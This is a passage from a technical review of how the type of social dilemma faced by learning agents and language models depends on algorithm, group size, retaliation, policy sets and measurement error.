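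The schedule changed what agents learned but did not give them a reason to defect. The same was true of the curriculum that taught agents to hunt in the gridworld stag hunt.

### Seven algorithms for the same water supply

Pretorius and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms in their water-management system. All seven use an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely. The algorithms differ in what the four valve controllers share:

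- With **IA2C**, each controller learns entirely on its own.
- With **NA2C**, **FPrint** and **ConseNet**, neighbouring controllers share information such as observations or policies, but do not send messages.
- With **DIAL**, **CommNet** and **NeurComm**, controllers also learn what messages to send each other.

In the main experiments, each controller's reward included a tenth of its neighbours' rewards. All the algorithms produced less restraint at high refill rates. When water was scarce, the algorithms differed, mostly according to whether their controllers exchanged messages. When each controller was trained only on its own reward, most of the algorithms without messages produced very little restraint at any refill rate.

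Pretorius and colleagues then estimated payoff curves for each algorithm at a refill rate of 0.055, using their cut-offs on restraint to classify controllers as cooperators or defectors. With most algorithms, a controller did better by cooperating unless all three of its co-players cooperated, in which case it did better by defecting. This is greed without fear, as in chicken, and the stable group has three cooperators and one defector. With DIAL and CommNet, the equilibrium also gave the highest total return, although cooperators and defectors received unequal shares.

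Pretorius and colleagues classify NeurComm as the only algorithm without a social dilemma. Its controllers did better by cooperating in every mix of cooperators and defectors, and the group did best when all four cooperated.

Their results for IA2C do not quite fit this classification. They report two equilibria, one with two cooperators and one with four. In a group with three cooperators, the last defector would gain by joining them, but any of the cooperators would gain by leaving. Together, these equilibria imply the following order:

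| Co-players who cooperate (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice under IA2C | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

With IA2C, defection is better only when an intermediate number of other agents cooperate, so there is neither fear when few cooperate nor greed when many do. The IA2C game would then fail the third condition for a social dilemma, including the version Pretorius and colleagues use. The group could still get stuck with two cooperators when four would be better for everyone, but this is a coordination problem that the conditions do not cover.

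The comparison still comes closest to showing that a property of the learner can change the type of game. The water supply and valves were the same for every algorithm, so the differences between the curves must come from the policies or from sampling error. Messages could plausibly have this effect, because if controllers can agree on when to close their valves, each may lose less by cooperating and waste less water.

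All seven algorithms used partial reward sharing, so it cannot by itself explain why NeurComm differed from the others. A one-tenth share is also small, making cooperation worthwhile only when the neighbours gain more than ten times what the cooperator loses. But the result still depends on the reward. When each controller was trained only on its own reward, full cooperation was stable and best for everyone with DIAL and CommNet, and no longer with NeurComm. The policies also differed, because each reward setting required new training.

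Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since some of the estimates rest on very few distinct matches. The results show that the choice of algorithm can matter, but they are weak evidence that NeurComm in particular removes the dilemma.

### Language models with fixed payoffs

Recent studies compare language models, which differ in capacity and training far more than the small networks in Gathering. In many of these studies, the researchers set the payoffs, so changing the model can affect only what players choose. Weng and Lee study how exploration affects cooperation among simpler learning agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on a network. The learning settings also cannot change that game's payoffs, R, S, T and P.

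*Coopshift* (2026) compares seven families of language models at different stages of post-training, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On average, models from later stages cooperated less than the base models in every symmetric two-choice game, at all four payoff settings reported. In these matches every player used the same version of the model, so changing the version also changed the partners. *Coopshift* also gives the different versions identical records of past play, to separate a model's own tendencies from its reaction to less cooperative partners.

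*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a related trend in a model trained on collective rewards. As training progressed, the agents' reasoning grew from about 700 words to about 1,100, but they coordinated less. The share that mentioned the safety of a guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, while explicit talk of self-interest did not increase. This resembles the caution of a player in a stag hunt. However, fear here means the difference P − S, which does not grow just because agents write about safety more often.

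*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depending on how much of a resource is available per agent. The study measures how well the group does, so it does not show whether the type of dilemma changes.

Patience also matters in these games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) placed four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model around a shared, renewable energy reserve. All three model families preserved the reserve when demand was at or below its peak replenishment rate, and overused it when demand was higher. In the scarcest condition, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times that peak rate.

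They also calculated how self-interested players would act if each maximised its own energy service over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, these players kept the reserve going, and depleted it only when they valued later service less. The models' overuse is therefore poor evidence that their incentives required it.

### Language models with measured payoffs

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the model changes the payoffs. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini either a collective or a selfish attitude, then asked them to write strategies for three repeated games and translate those strategies into code. There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, so the researchers could play many mixes of collective and selfish strategies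 from the same model.

The payoffs of a single round were the same whichever model wrote the strategy. In a four-player public goods game, for example, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.5. But a strategy runs for 20 rounds and can respond to what others did, so the long-run payoffs can differ between models. One model's collective strategies might stop contributing when others defect, while another's might continue.

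Group welfare differed substantially between models. Gemini's collective and selfish strategies were the hardest to tell apart in all three games, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about cooperation and defection. For each mix of strategies, however, the analysis reports only the welfare of the whole group. A fall in this total as selfish strategies become more common shows that they harm the group, but not whether an individual gains by using one. To classify the game, researchers would need separate returns for collective and selfish players.

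*CoopEval* (2026) does report payoffs for individual players, in tables where each player chooses a language model to play for it. As in the diagrams of small and large networks, the players choose between agents rather than between cooperation and defection.

In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues estimated separate curves for cooperators and defectors, but only for GPT-6-Luna. Other models' results suggest that their curves might have looked different. When every agent played for its own score in OpenHarvest, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a return of 13.5, compared with 8.9 for GPT-6-Luna. Claude ate 72% of its apples at their most valuable stage, while GPT-6-Luna ate 42% of its apples at that stage, and Claude's orchards lasted much longer.

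GPT-6-Luna's curves have the form of a prisoner's dilemma. If group-minded Claude agents could keep an orchard alive, mutual cooperation would yield more, and a defector that stripped the trees would have more to lose. Greed could then disappear, leaving a stag hunt. But Claude might also be better at exploiting cooperators, which would raise the defector's return. Running the same role instructions with Claude would show which happens. Plotting each round separately would also help, because Guo and colleagues averaged the curves over five rounds in which the agents were still learning the hidden rules.

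### Separating skill from the choice to cooperate

Among these factors, only the learning algorithm has produced different types of game in measured payoffs under the same rules. That result comes from the water-management study, which used small samples and partly shared rewards. Training time changed the payoffs in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, but probably did not turn one classic dilemma into another. Network size clearly affects behaviour, but its effect on the type of game has not been tested.

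A direct test in Gathering would train cooperators and defectors at two network sizes and estimate a payoff matrix for each size, using the same map and apple supply. Researchers would then match cooperators with small networks against defectors with large ones, and the reverse. If greed rose only when the defectors had large networks, the likely cause would be better aim. If greed fell when the cooperators had large networks, they would probably have learned to dodge or to share the apples more efficiently. Each size would need several training runs, because one agent that happened to learn unusually good aim could otherwise look like an effect of network size.

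## How group size changes the dilemma

The same rules can present a dilemma to four agents and none to two. The simplest case is the linear public goods game, in which each of N players has one unit and either keeps it or pays it into a fund. The fund multiplies all contributions by k and pays every player an equal share, including those who gave nothing. If x of a player's co-players contribute, the payoffs are

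C(x) = k(x + 1)/N  and  D(x) = 1 + kx/N

A contributor gives up one unit and gets k/N back, so contributing changes its own payoff by k/N − 1, whatever the others do. With k = 3, a contributor gains 0.5 in a group of two, breaks even in a group of three, and loses 0.25 in a group of four. At all three sizes, each player gets 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Two players therefore face no dilemma, while four face a prisoner's dilemma.

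As the group grows, the game never passes through chicken or stag hunt, because the gap between the curves is the same at every x, so fear and greed appear together. The dilemma gets stronger with group size, and scaled greed rises from 0.125 with four players to 0.35 with ten, but it never reaches 0.5.

*Generalized Social Dilemmas* (Broom, Pattni and Rychtář, 2018) defines social dilemmas across all group sizes. In its version, a contribution costs K and adds V to the pot, so defecting gives the higher payoff whenever V/N is below K. A game with V between K and 2K is therefore a dilemma for every group of two or more.

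All of this assumes that contributors get back a share of their own contribution, and that this share shrinks as the group grows. In Broom and colleagues' Charitable Prisoner's Dilemma, contributors get nothing back from their own gift, so a giver loses K in a group of any size. If a contribution gives every member a fixed benefit, as a lighthouse does, the contributor's loss also stays the same, but mutual cooperation becomes more valuable as the group grows. Experiments with people give mixed results too. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game and less in an N-person prisoner's dilemma.

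Larger groups can even remove greed if contributions reinforce each other. Suppose the pot is split equally, the first contribution adds 1.2 to it, each further one adds 1.5 times as much as the one before, and contributing costs 1. With two or three players, the last contributor gets back only 0.9, so defecting is dominant. With four, the last contributor gets back just over 1, while a lone contributor gets back 0.3. This removes greed but leaves fear, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) similarly finds that larger groups can promote cooperation when contributions reinforce each other in this way, though groups of moderate size may do worst.

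### Fixed thresholds

Many tasks need a certain number of helpers, and further help adds nothing. Take the earlier five-player example with its payoffs divided by ten, so that every player receives 1 if at least three contribute, and contributing costs 0.3. Changing the number of players has this effect:

| Players (N) | Defecting pays more when x is | Contributing pays more when x is | Fear | Greed | Highest chance of being the decisive third |
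|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 1 | Never | No dilemma | No dilemma | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 2 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 or 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 3 or 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0, 1 or 3 to 11 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.299 |

Two players cannot reach the threshold, so they do better by not trying. Three players face a stag hunt. When a fourth player joins, one player can free-ride on the other three, which adds greed. Each additional player extends the region of greed by one value of x, while fear stays at x = 0 and x = 1.

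The last column comes from a model in De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*. Groups of N form at random from a very large population in which a share p cooperates. With a threshold of m, a player's contribution is decisive with probability

π(p) = (N−1 choose m−1) × p^(m−1) × (1 − p)^(N−m)

Contributing raises a player's expected payoff only if this probability is above the cost. Its maximum value, reached at p = (m − 1)/(N − 1), falls as N grows. At a cost of 0.3 and a threshold of three, some cooperation can survive in groups of up to eleven. In groups of twelve, the maximum is just below 0.3, so cooperation dies out and De Jaegher classifies the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

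In a group of twelve, contributing still gives an agent a higher payoff when exactly two others contribute (x = 2). If the same twelve agents keep playing and three of them contribute, none of the three gains by stopping. Agents that train together can settle into fixed roles as contributors and non-contributors, but agents drawn from a large pool and regrouped each episode cannot know whether two others will contribute. A researcher can therefore classify the same rules and the same N as different games, depending on how they form the groups.

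If the threshold rises with the group, so that everyone must contribute, the game remains a stag hunt at every size but becomes harder as the group grows. At a cost of 0.3, contributing is worthwhile when each co-player contributes with a probability of at least 30% in a pair, 74% in a group of five and 87% in a group of ten. If one contributor is enough, the game has greed but no fear at any size, as in chicken.

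The N-person snowdrift game belongs to this last kind. Several drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, any one of them can clear it, and those who shovel share the work equally. If clearing the road takes total effort c, a driver who stops shovelling when everyone else shovels saves only c/N, so greed at full cooperation shrinks as the group grows. Yet *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (2008) finds that the share of cooperators also falls, roughly as 1/N in large groups. The average number of shovellers in a large group therefore hardly changes, which is reasonable when one is enough to clear the road. A lower share of cooperators in a larger group is not enough to show that the motive to defect is stronger.

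### Adding agents to Commons Harvest and Clean Up

In a grid world, nobody sets k or the threshold directly, but researchers can train agents in groups of increasing size. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes runs in Commons Harvest and Clean Up that began with one agent and added others until there were seven. Each agent learned from its own reward, and each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. The researchers repeated the process with five random seeds.

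In Commons Harvest, the group's total return was highest with a single agent. Outcomes stayed good in all five seeds with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven. The agents quickly ate every apple, and nothing could grow back. The researchers explain that whoever picks an apple gets all of it, while every agent shares the loss from slower regrowth. In a larger group, each agent bears less of the loss it causes.

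This is the k/N calculation in reverse. Suppose that picking one apple too many reduces the group's future harvest by L apples, which the agents would have shared equally. The picker gains one apple and loses L/N, so overharvesting benefits the picker once N is greater than L. If L were between four and five, the change would come between four and five agents, as it did in the runs.

The paper's estimate of the self-interest level suggests a smaller loss. In this simple model, an agent that keeps a share s of its reward prefers restraint when s is below L/N. The estimate for seven agents was 0.29 to 0.33, which implies that L is only 2.0 to 2.3 and that even three agents should overharvest. One possible reason for the gap is that the agents in the growing groups kept the restraint they had learned in smaller groups, while those in the reward-sharing runs started out selfish. Another is that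 L may fall as agents are added, because another agent is then more likely to eat the apple before it can help others grow.

Other things changed along with the number of agents. The map and its regrowth rule stayed the same, so seven agents had fewer apples each than two did. The larger groups also came later in training, and the fifth agent joined after 36,000 episodes. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, longer training alone led a group of fixed size to strip the map. Agents can also interfere with each other without a conflict of interest. When all seven shared their rewards equally, they collected less in total than one agent did alone, so they would have earned more if six of them had stayed in a corner.

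Clean Up showed no collapse, and the group's return rose steadily with each additional agent. However, the researchers had multiplied the growth rates of both apples and pollution by N/7, partly to preserve the incentives and partly because pollution at the standard rate builds up faster than one agent can remove it. Without this scaling, the smallest groups could have failed simply because they had too few cleaners.

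The scaling keeps potential apple growth and pollution per agent constant, so an extra agent does not reduce everyone's supply. It also makes much of the rise in total return automatic, since a group of six gets twice the growth rate of a group of three. The runs therefore don't show what would happen if agents were added to a river with a fixed rate of pollution, where it would be easier to find enough cleaners but the apples would be divided among more agents. The number of cleaners needed still rises during the runs, from one when pollution is slow to two working at once at the full rate for seven agents. The map is not scaled, so the distance between river and orchard stays the same.

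The total can also rise despite free-riding. At the end of this stage, a recording of one seed showed three of the seven agents cleaning at the start of the episode. They left to eat as soon as apples appeared and returned only when the apples stopped growing. Sharing rewards later raised the group's return, so the seven agents had been cleaning less than was best for the group.

The researchers drew payoff curves only for the full groups, so these runs show what agents learned at each group size but not what the payoffs were. The collapse in Commons Harvest could mean that greed first appeared with the fifth agent, or that it was already present in smaller groups but the agents had not acted on it.

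### Separating group size from crowding

Adding agents to a fixed map reduces both each agent's share of the consequences of its own actions and the resources available per agent. Broom and colleagues put games in which an extra player never benefits the others, even if it cooperates, in a separate class called commons dilemmas. Their example is an N-player version of hawk-dove. Doves share a prize V equally if no hawk is present and flee otherwise. Hawks fight over the prize, one wins it, and each of the others loses K.

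With K = 1, the effect of a larger group depends on whether the prize grows too:

| Players | Prize fixed at 2.5: greed | Fear | Type | Prize of 1.25 per player: greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1.25 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.17 | Prisoner's dilemma | 2.5 | 0.58 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 1.88 | −0.13 | Chicken | 3.75 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

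When the prize is fixed, adding a fourth player makes fighting among hawks so unprofitable that a lone dove does better by fleeing. Fear then disappears, and the game becomes chicken. Fear stays positive at every group size if the prize grows in proportion to the group, so the change to chicken results from more players competing for the same prize.

Group size can also change the type of game when resources per agent stay the same. In their study of strategies written by language models, Willis and colleagues use a common-pool game in which the stock starts at its capacity of four units per player. In each of 20 rounds, each of the N players takes either 1/(2N) or 1/N of the current stock. If a fraction u of the capacity is left after the harvest, the stock grows back to u + 2u(1 − u). If all players take the smaller share, half the stock is left and it recovers completely, but if all take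 the larger share, they empty it in one round.

The simplest policies are to harvest lightly in every round (cooperate) or heavily in every round (defect). At every group size, each player gets 40 if all cooperate and 4 if all defect. The rules give these payoffs for a lone defector and a lone cooperator:

| Players | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Greed | Fear | Order of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
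| 2 | 12.5 | 6.2 | −27.5 | −2.2 | C above D throughout: no dilemma |
| 3 | 30.0 | 3.7 | −10.0 | 0.3 | D above C, then C above D: stag hunt |
| 4 | 46.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.9 | D above C at both ends, C above D between |
| 16 | 74.7 | 2.2 | 34.7 | 1.8 | D above C throughout: prisoner's dilemma |

In a pair, a lone defector ruins a stock it needs itself. Among sixteen players, the same behaviour lowers the stock by less than a tenth, and the defector keeps taking a double share. The dilemma arises only because a defector's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows, since players in the larger group start with no less than those in a pair. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) studies the limiting case, where each individual's effect on the resource is negligible and no one can save it by acting alone.

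Language models wrote more complicated strategies for this game, which can respond to the stock and to the number of cooperators in the last round. Willis and colleagues played these strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Gemini's strategies managed the stock well in groups of four, whatever the mix of collective and selfish instructions. In groups of 64, even a group with only collective instructions reached a level of welfare just halfway between the worst and best outcomes.

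The researchers also simulated users who copy the models and instructions of more successful peers. Average welfare ended at 91% in groups of four and 15% in groups of 64. Some of this difference may come from how the groups form rather than from the payoffs within them. The researchers point out that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective strategies by chance, and users then copy those strategies because they succeed.

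The other two games scale differently. In the public goods game, the multiplier stays at 2, so a contributor's loss per round grows from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.99 in a group of 256, which strengthens the incentive to defect. In the third game, at least half of the group has to contribute to prevent a disaster. In a single round, at every group size, contributing gives a player a higher payoff than defecting only when exactly one more contributor is needed. Welfare in groups with a selfish majority still fell faster as the groups grew. Larger groups don't strengthen the incentive to defect in this game, but they make each player less likely to be the one whose contribution prevents the disaster.

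### Measuring curves at several group sizes

Few studies estimate payoff curves for the same environment at several group sizes. Willis and colleagues' welfare measurements come closest, but they combine the returns of collective and selfish players. Guo and colleagues' OpenSocialJax curves are all for groups of five.

Some researchers measure a small group and apply the result to a larger one. Altmann and colleagues used their payoff table for two agents in Harvest to explain why their method should also work with twelve, but the table may not apply to the larger group. Their defectors stun rivals and strip the apples, and a stunned agent cannot act for 25 steps. With two agents, one hit leaves the attacker alone on the map, but with twelve, ten other rivals are still eating, so the hit gains the attacker much less. But a defector among twelve also bears a smaller share of the damage from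 overharvesting. These two effects push greed in opposite directions, and only matches with twelve agents could show which is larger.

A population can grow without enlarging the group each agent plays in. Weng and Lee's agents play only with their four neighbours on a square lattice, so adding rows adds agents, but each agent still plays four games. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the interacting population across its full range and found nonlinear effects that differed between models. However, their agents played a coordination game, so they had no incentive to exploit one another.

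To find out how group size changes the dilemma in Commons Harvest, researchers would need full payoff curves for several group sizes, such as two, three, four, five and seven agents. Those five sizes require testing 26 mixes of cooperators and defectors, each with several independently trained policies. "Cooperator" and "defector" would need the same definition at every group size. For example, a defector could be an agent that takes the last apple in a patch. Training policies in groups of varying size would help, since an agent that has only ever played with six others may behave oddly with only one other.

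The same policies would then play under three conditions:

1. The number of agents grows and the map stays the same.
2. The number of agents grows and the supply of apples grows with it.
3. The number of agents stays the same and the supply shrinks, so that each agent has as few apples as in the larger groups of the first condition.

If greed appeared in the first two conditions but not the third, the cause would be group size. If it appeared in the first and third but not the second, the cause would be crowding.

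The second condition is the hardest to design. Copying the map once for every few agents would keep apples per agent constant, but the agents might then spread out and meet only a few neighbours, as on the lattice. Raising the regrowth rate on the original map would keep them together, but patches would also recover faster from overharvesting, which would change how much damage a defector does. Adding trees to the existing patches would also speed up regrowth, because each apple would have more apples nearby. Running at least two of these versions would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

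## When the named dilemma can be wrong

Researchers have given the same environment different names, as with Commons Harvest, and mislabelled policies can explain some of these disagreements. But a name can also mislead when every policy is labelled correctly. The cooperators may retaliate, or a policy outside the cooperator and defector sets may do better than any policy in them. The averages may combine several different games, and the difference that decides between two names may be smaller than its measurement error.

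### Cooperators that retaliate

Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the standard payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Each commits to one policy for all ten rounds. If the only policies are always cooperate and always defect, every payoff is ten times larger and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

We can replace the unconditional cooperator with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, it earns 0 in the first round and the defector earns 4. Both earn 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds.

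| Cooperating policy | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 13 | 10 | −17 | 1 | Stag hunt |

Both rows use the same rules. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gains in the first round, then misses out on mutual cooperation in the other nine. Over n rounds, greed is 3 − 2n and fear is always 1, so two rounds are enough to change the classification from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt.

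Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, makes the same point for games with no fixed end. In the example, R is 3, S is 1, T is 4 and P is 2, and after each round there is a 60% chance of another. The cooperating policy, Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A match lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so the expected payoffs over a match are R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5, which make it a stag hunt. If the chance of another round were below 50%, greed would be positive again and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

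Skyrms concludes that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of trust in a stag hunt, rather than solving it. The problem is serious in this example because Trigger is the better choice only if at least two-thirds of potential partners also use it. In the ten-round game, one tit-for-tat player in 18 is enough to make tit-for-tat the better choice.

Some responsive policies do not change how the game is classified. Hilbe and colleagues' game with an always-rich resource remained a prisoner's dilemma under win-stay, lose-shift, because this policy cooperates with a constant defector every second round.

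Trained agents can have the same effect as tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a conditional cooperator called amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat). It has a cooperative policy, trained on the sum of both agents' rewards, and a defecting policy, trained on individual reward. amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, amTFT simulates the game with and without the departure to estimate what the partner gained. Once these gains total more than a threshold, amTFT switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

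They also tested a stricter agent, Grim, which defects for the rest of the game as soon as its partner takes any action that the cooperative policy would not have chosen. The test environment was the Coin Game on a five-by-five grid, with 1,000 matches for each pairing. Using each of the three policies in turn as the cooperator gives three different results:

| Cooperating policy | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Type |
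|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 109 | 2 | 41 | 58 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 32 | 2 | −31 | 16 | Stag hunt |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No dilemma |

Two Grim agents earn no more than two defectors, because each mistakes harmless differences in how the other moves for defection. The payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is then no higher than the payoff for mutual defection (P), so the game does not meet the usual conditions for a social dilemma.

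Whether an agent can retaliate depends partly on its memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the board in the Coin Game does not show who took which coin earlier, so an agent that sees only the current board cannot reward past cooperation. Leibo and colleagues' agents also choose each action from their current view alone. They can respond to a rival that is aiming at them, but not to a hit they took a hundred steps ago. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, can respond to past actions as well.

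To check for retaliation, researchers can measure the cooperators' behaviour separately against each kind of partner. If cooperators in the Coin Game take many more coins of the wrong colour when they play defectors than when they play other cooperators, they are conditional cooperators. Researchers should then label them that way in the payoff table and preferably add a second table for cooperators that do not retaliate.

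### Policies outside the two sets

In the ten-round stag hunt, two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium if a player can also follow tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the last. Against tit-for-tat, that policy earns 31, compared with 30 for tit-for-tat itself. Cooperation appears stable when the only alternative is constant defection, because a player who switches to it falls from 30 to 13.

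The incentive to defect then extends to earlier rounds. If both players defect only in the last round, each earns 28, but either could earn 29 by defecting in the last two. Starting to defect one round earlier than the other player gains 1 each time, until both defect in every round. Skyrms's version avoids this because no round is certain to be the last. Many grid-world episodes have a fixed length, but an agent can exploit this only if it can tell how much time is left.

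*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) also notes that deviating in the last round is profitable, but gives a reason not to overstate this. Over 100 rounds with R = 3 and P = 1, tit-for-tat players each collect 297 before anyone deviates, nearly three times the 100 that each constant defector earns in the whole match. The size of the gain from deviating therefore matters as well as its existence.

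A third policy can also weaken an equilibrium without earning more itself. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how unconditional cooperators can spread through a population of tit-for-tat players and make it vulnerable to defectors. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators earn 30 with each other, so selection does not stop the unconditional cooperators from spreading. Once they make up more than 63% of the population, a newcomer that always defects earns more than 30.

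Researchers can look for missing policies by training a new agent against the old ones:

1. Fix one player to policies from the cooperating set.
2. Train a new agent against them on its own reward, starting some runs from an untrained network and others from copies of a cooperator or a defector.
3. Compare the new agent's return with R.
4. Repeat the process against the defecting set and compare the return with P.
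5. If the new agent earns clearly more in either case, add its policy to the table and estimate the payoffs again.

Such training ideally produces a best response, the policy with the highest possible payoff against the fixed policies. A player's regret is the amount it could gain by switching to that policy. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) calls a set of choices an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Two tit-for-tat players in the ten-round game are in such an equilibrium for ε = 1, since no policy can earn more than 31 against tit-for-tat.

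*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys methods that automate this process. They estimate a table for a few policies, choose a combination of those policies, train each player's best response to it, add the new policies to the table and repeat. They stop after a set number of rounds or when the estimated regret is small enough. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) applies the basic idea to a simulated auction, where traders have infinitely many strategies and the table contains only a few.

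Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a version of the test in the Coin Game. New agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated and to defect against a defector, but they learned to cooperate with amTFT. This gives the stag hunt in the second row of the Coin Game table some support beyond the two policies in it. They could not run the test in their other environment, a version of the video game Pong, because the learning algorithm was unstable at the required discount rate.

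Finding a better policy shows that a supposed equilibrium isn't one, but failing to find a better policy is weaker evidence that the equilibrium holds, because the learner may have missed it, as agents missed joint hunting in the gridworld stag hunt. A skilled opponent can also slow learning. New agents paired with a trained defector in the Coin Game had trouble learning anything at first, because the defector reached the coins before they did.

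The search also takes a lot of computation. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) explains that measuring regret generally requires a best response in the full game, which is often hard to compute. It suggests judging a set of policies by the lowest regret of any combination of them. Adding policies can never raise that minimum, so it measures how close the set has come to containing an equilibrium of the whole environment.

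A better policy outside the payoff table does not change R, S, T or P. Tit-for-tat and constant defection still form a stag hunt after someone discovers a policy that defects in the last round. But mutual cooperation, though stable in the table, may not be stable in the environment.

### The defence of a restricted table

Leibo and colleagues describe the payoff matrix as a summary of what would happen "if cooperate and defect policies were selected as one-shot decisions", so the method was not meant to cover every policy. Their definition also includes the two sets of policies. The different results for amTFT and unconditional cooperation are therefore consistent, because each describes a different choice in the same Coin Game.

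Wellman and colleagues add that a table restricted to a few strategies is directly relevant when those strategies represent how participants behave. Analysts can then bring the table closer to the full game by adding strategies step by step.

This defence answers the objections about retaliation and missing policies well, as long as researchers apply the name to the policies as well as to the environment. But it makes the choice of policies more important. A table based on unconditional cooperators and defectors may be accurate but of little use for predicting how agents that retaliate will behave. The defence also assumes that the four averages describe the sampled policies correctly, which they may not.

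### Averages that combine different games

The cooperating set may contain several kinds of cooperator. If half of it plays tit-for-tat in the ten-round game and half always cooperates, R is 30, S is 4.5, T is 26.5 and P is 10. Greed is then −3.5 and fear is 5.5, so the average payoffs are those of a stag hunt. However, defecting earns 10 more than cooperating against an unconditional cooperator and 17 less against tit-for-tat. If more than 63% of the set cooperated unconditionally, the average payoffs would be those of a prisoner's dilemma, although no individual policy had changed.

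Cooperators from separate training runs may also fail to work together. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning a cooperator from one pair can play with one from another pair without lowering the total return or changing how the two players divide it. This may not hold in Wolfpack, where some wolves meet before hunting and others wait at the prey.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two wolves earn 13 each if they cooperate in the same way and 7 each if they do not. Let S be 4, T be 11 and P be 7.5 in both cases:

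| Cooperators matched | R | Greed | Fear | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 13 | −2 | 3.5 | Stag hunt |
| Different methods | 7 | 4 | 3.5 | No dilemma, since R is below P |
| Half of each | 10 | 1 | 3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The average indicates a prisoner's dilemma, but neither kind of match is one. The average would correctly describe the situation of a wolf that has to choose a policy before it knows which kind of cooperator it will meet, but not that of a pair that has trained together. Publishing the return for every pair of policies, not just the four averages, would let readers see the difference.

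The named dilemma can also be wrong when players differ in ability, access to resources or rewards, because the formal definition of Leibo and colleagues assumes that both players receive the same R, S, T and P. Averaging two players with opposite motives can produce a game that neither of them faces. The average also gives more weight to whichever player has larger rewards. If one player's greed is −5 because its apples are worth ten points each, and the other's is 1, the average is −2, which hides the second player's temptation to defect.

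Demir and colleagues compare agents by rescaling each one's payoffs to its own range. In their example, one suspect has a previous conviction and the other does not, but after rescaling both get 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection. Rescaling makes the strength of each motive comparable, but it does not justify averaging players whose motives have opposite signs, so each role still needs its own classification.

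The type of dilemma can also depend on the starting state. The dilemma conditions need to hold from only one starting state, so another may lead to a different type or to no dilemma. In a version of Clean Up for human players, apples grow at full speed until pollution covers 30% of the river. If an episode started with a clean river and ended before pollution reached that level, nobody would have any reason to clean, and the group would do best if nobody did. If the river started too dirty for apples to grow, a group that never cleaned would earn nothing.

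Researchers sometimes change the starting state between training and measurement. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) trained agents starting from a fully polluted river and an empty orchard, then evaluated them starting from a clean river and a full orchard to match the human version. This is reasonable for comparing agents with people, but a payoff diagram from one starting state may not hold for the other. Drawing a separate diagram for each state would show whether the type of dilemma changes.

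### Differences smaller than the measurement error

A small error in the estimated payoffs can make a prisoner's dilemma look like a stag hunt when T is close to R, or like chicken when P is close to S. Researchers therefore need intervals for T − R and P − S.

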